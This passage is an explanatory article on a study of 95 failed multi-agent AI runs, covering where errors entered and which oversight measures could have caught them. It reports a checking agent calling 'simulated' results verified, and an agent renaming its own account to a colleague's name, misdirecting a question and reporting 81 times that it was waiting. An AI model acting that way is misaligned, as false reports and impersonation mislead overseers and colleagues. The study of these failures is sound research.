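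Some newer systems hold outgoing actions in a queue until checks are complete, or record which actions have already taken effect. Others take a compensating action, such as issuing a refund, but this can fail and doesn't restore everything. The museum could post a correction, but some guests would still arrive at the wrong time. A system therefore has to check an action before taking it if the effects can't be fully reversed.

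### Where errors entered in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues also examined which measures might have stopped real failures. Their November 2026 study covers 95 failed runs by six systems of agents, 88 of them from the Who&When dataset. For each run, they looked for the earliest error whose effects reached the failure. This error was usually a wrong decision or an invented fact, and it typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. The failure appeared later, after a median gap of 67% of the run's length. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, the error came before the step that human annotators marked as decisive, often because the initial plan already contained the false assumption.

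In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7. In one case, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified.

An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the error. In a simple model from the paper, a healthy run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of causing final failure. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if agents never repair errors, compared with about 60% if agents have a 25% chance of repairing each error at each step.

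The researchers then judged which measures could have detected and reached each error. Several measures could apply to the same run, but only one was the most direct.

| Measure | Could have reached the error | Most direct measure |
|---|---|---|
| Separate judge that reads the evidence | 74% | 11 runs |
| Goals, limits and permissions fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 runs |
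| Rule that stops a run without progress | 40% | 14 runs |
| Recording the source of each stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | 0 runs |
| Tests | 21% | 8 runs |
| Checkpoint | 1% | 0 runs |

Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs, even though checkpoints come last in the table. Both results can be true if another measure has to find the error first. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would probably have made the same error again.

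These percentages come from judgments that Claude, a language model, made about transcripts. Nobody reran the agents with the measures in place, and the paper reports no agreement figures from human annotators. The 74% for a separate judge depends on the judge recognising the important evidence, which models often fail to do when they look for the source of a failure. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often each measure would interrupt a run that was going well. None of the sampled runs had lasting effects on outside systems, so the study provides little evidence about irreversible acts.

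In another example from the paper, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. A rule against changing accounts would have prevented the first error, a check of the recipient would have caught the second, and a limit on waiting would have ended the run. Restoring the agent's memory would still have left the account with the wrong name.

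The study also found errors that came from the software around the agents. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by a hand-designed team, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had given. The dataset's labels blame an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of those failures. An ordinary rule in the program to report the crash would have prevented these answers. More votes or a better judge among the agents would not have helped, because the agents had already stopped when the program printed them.
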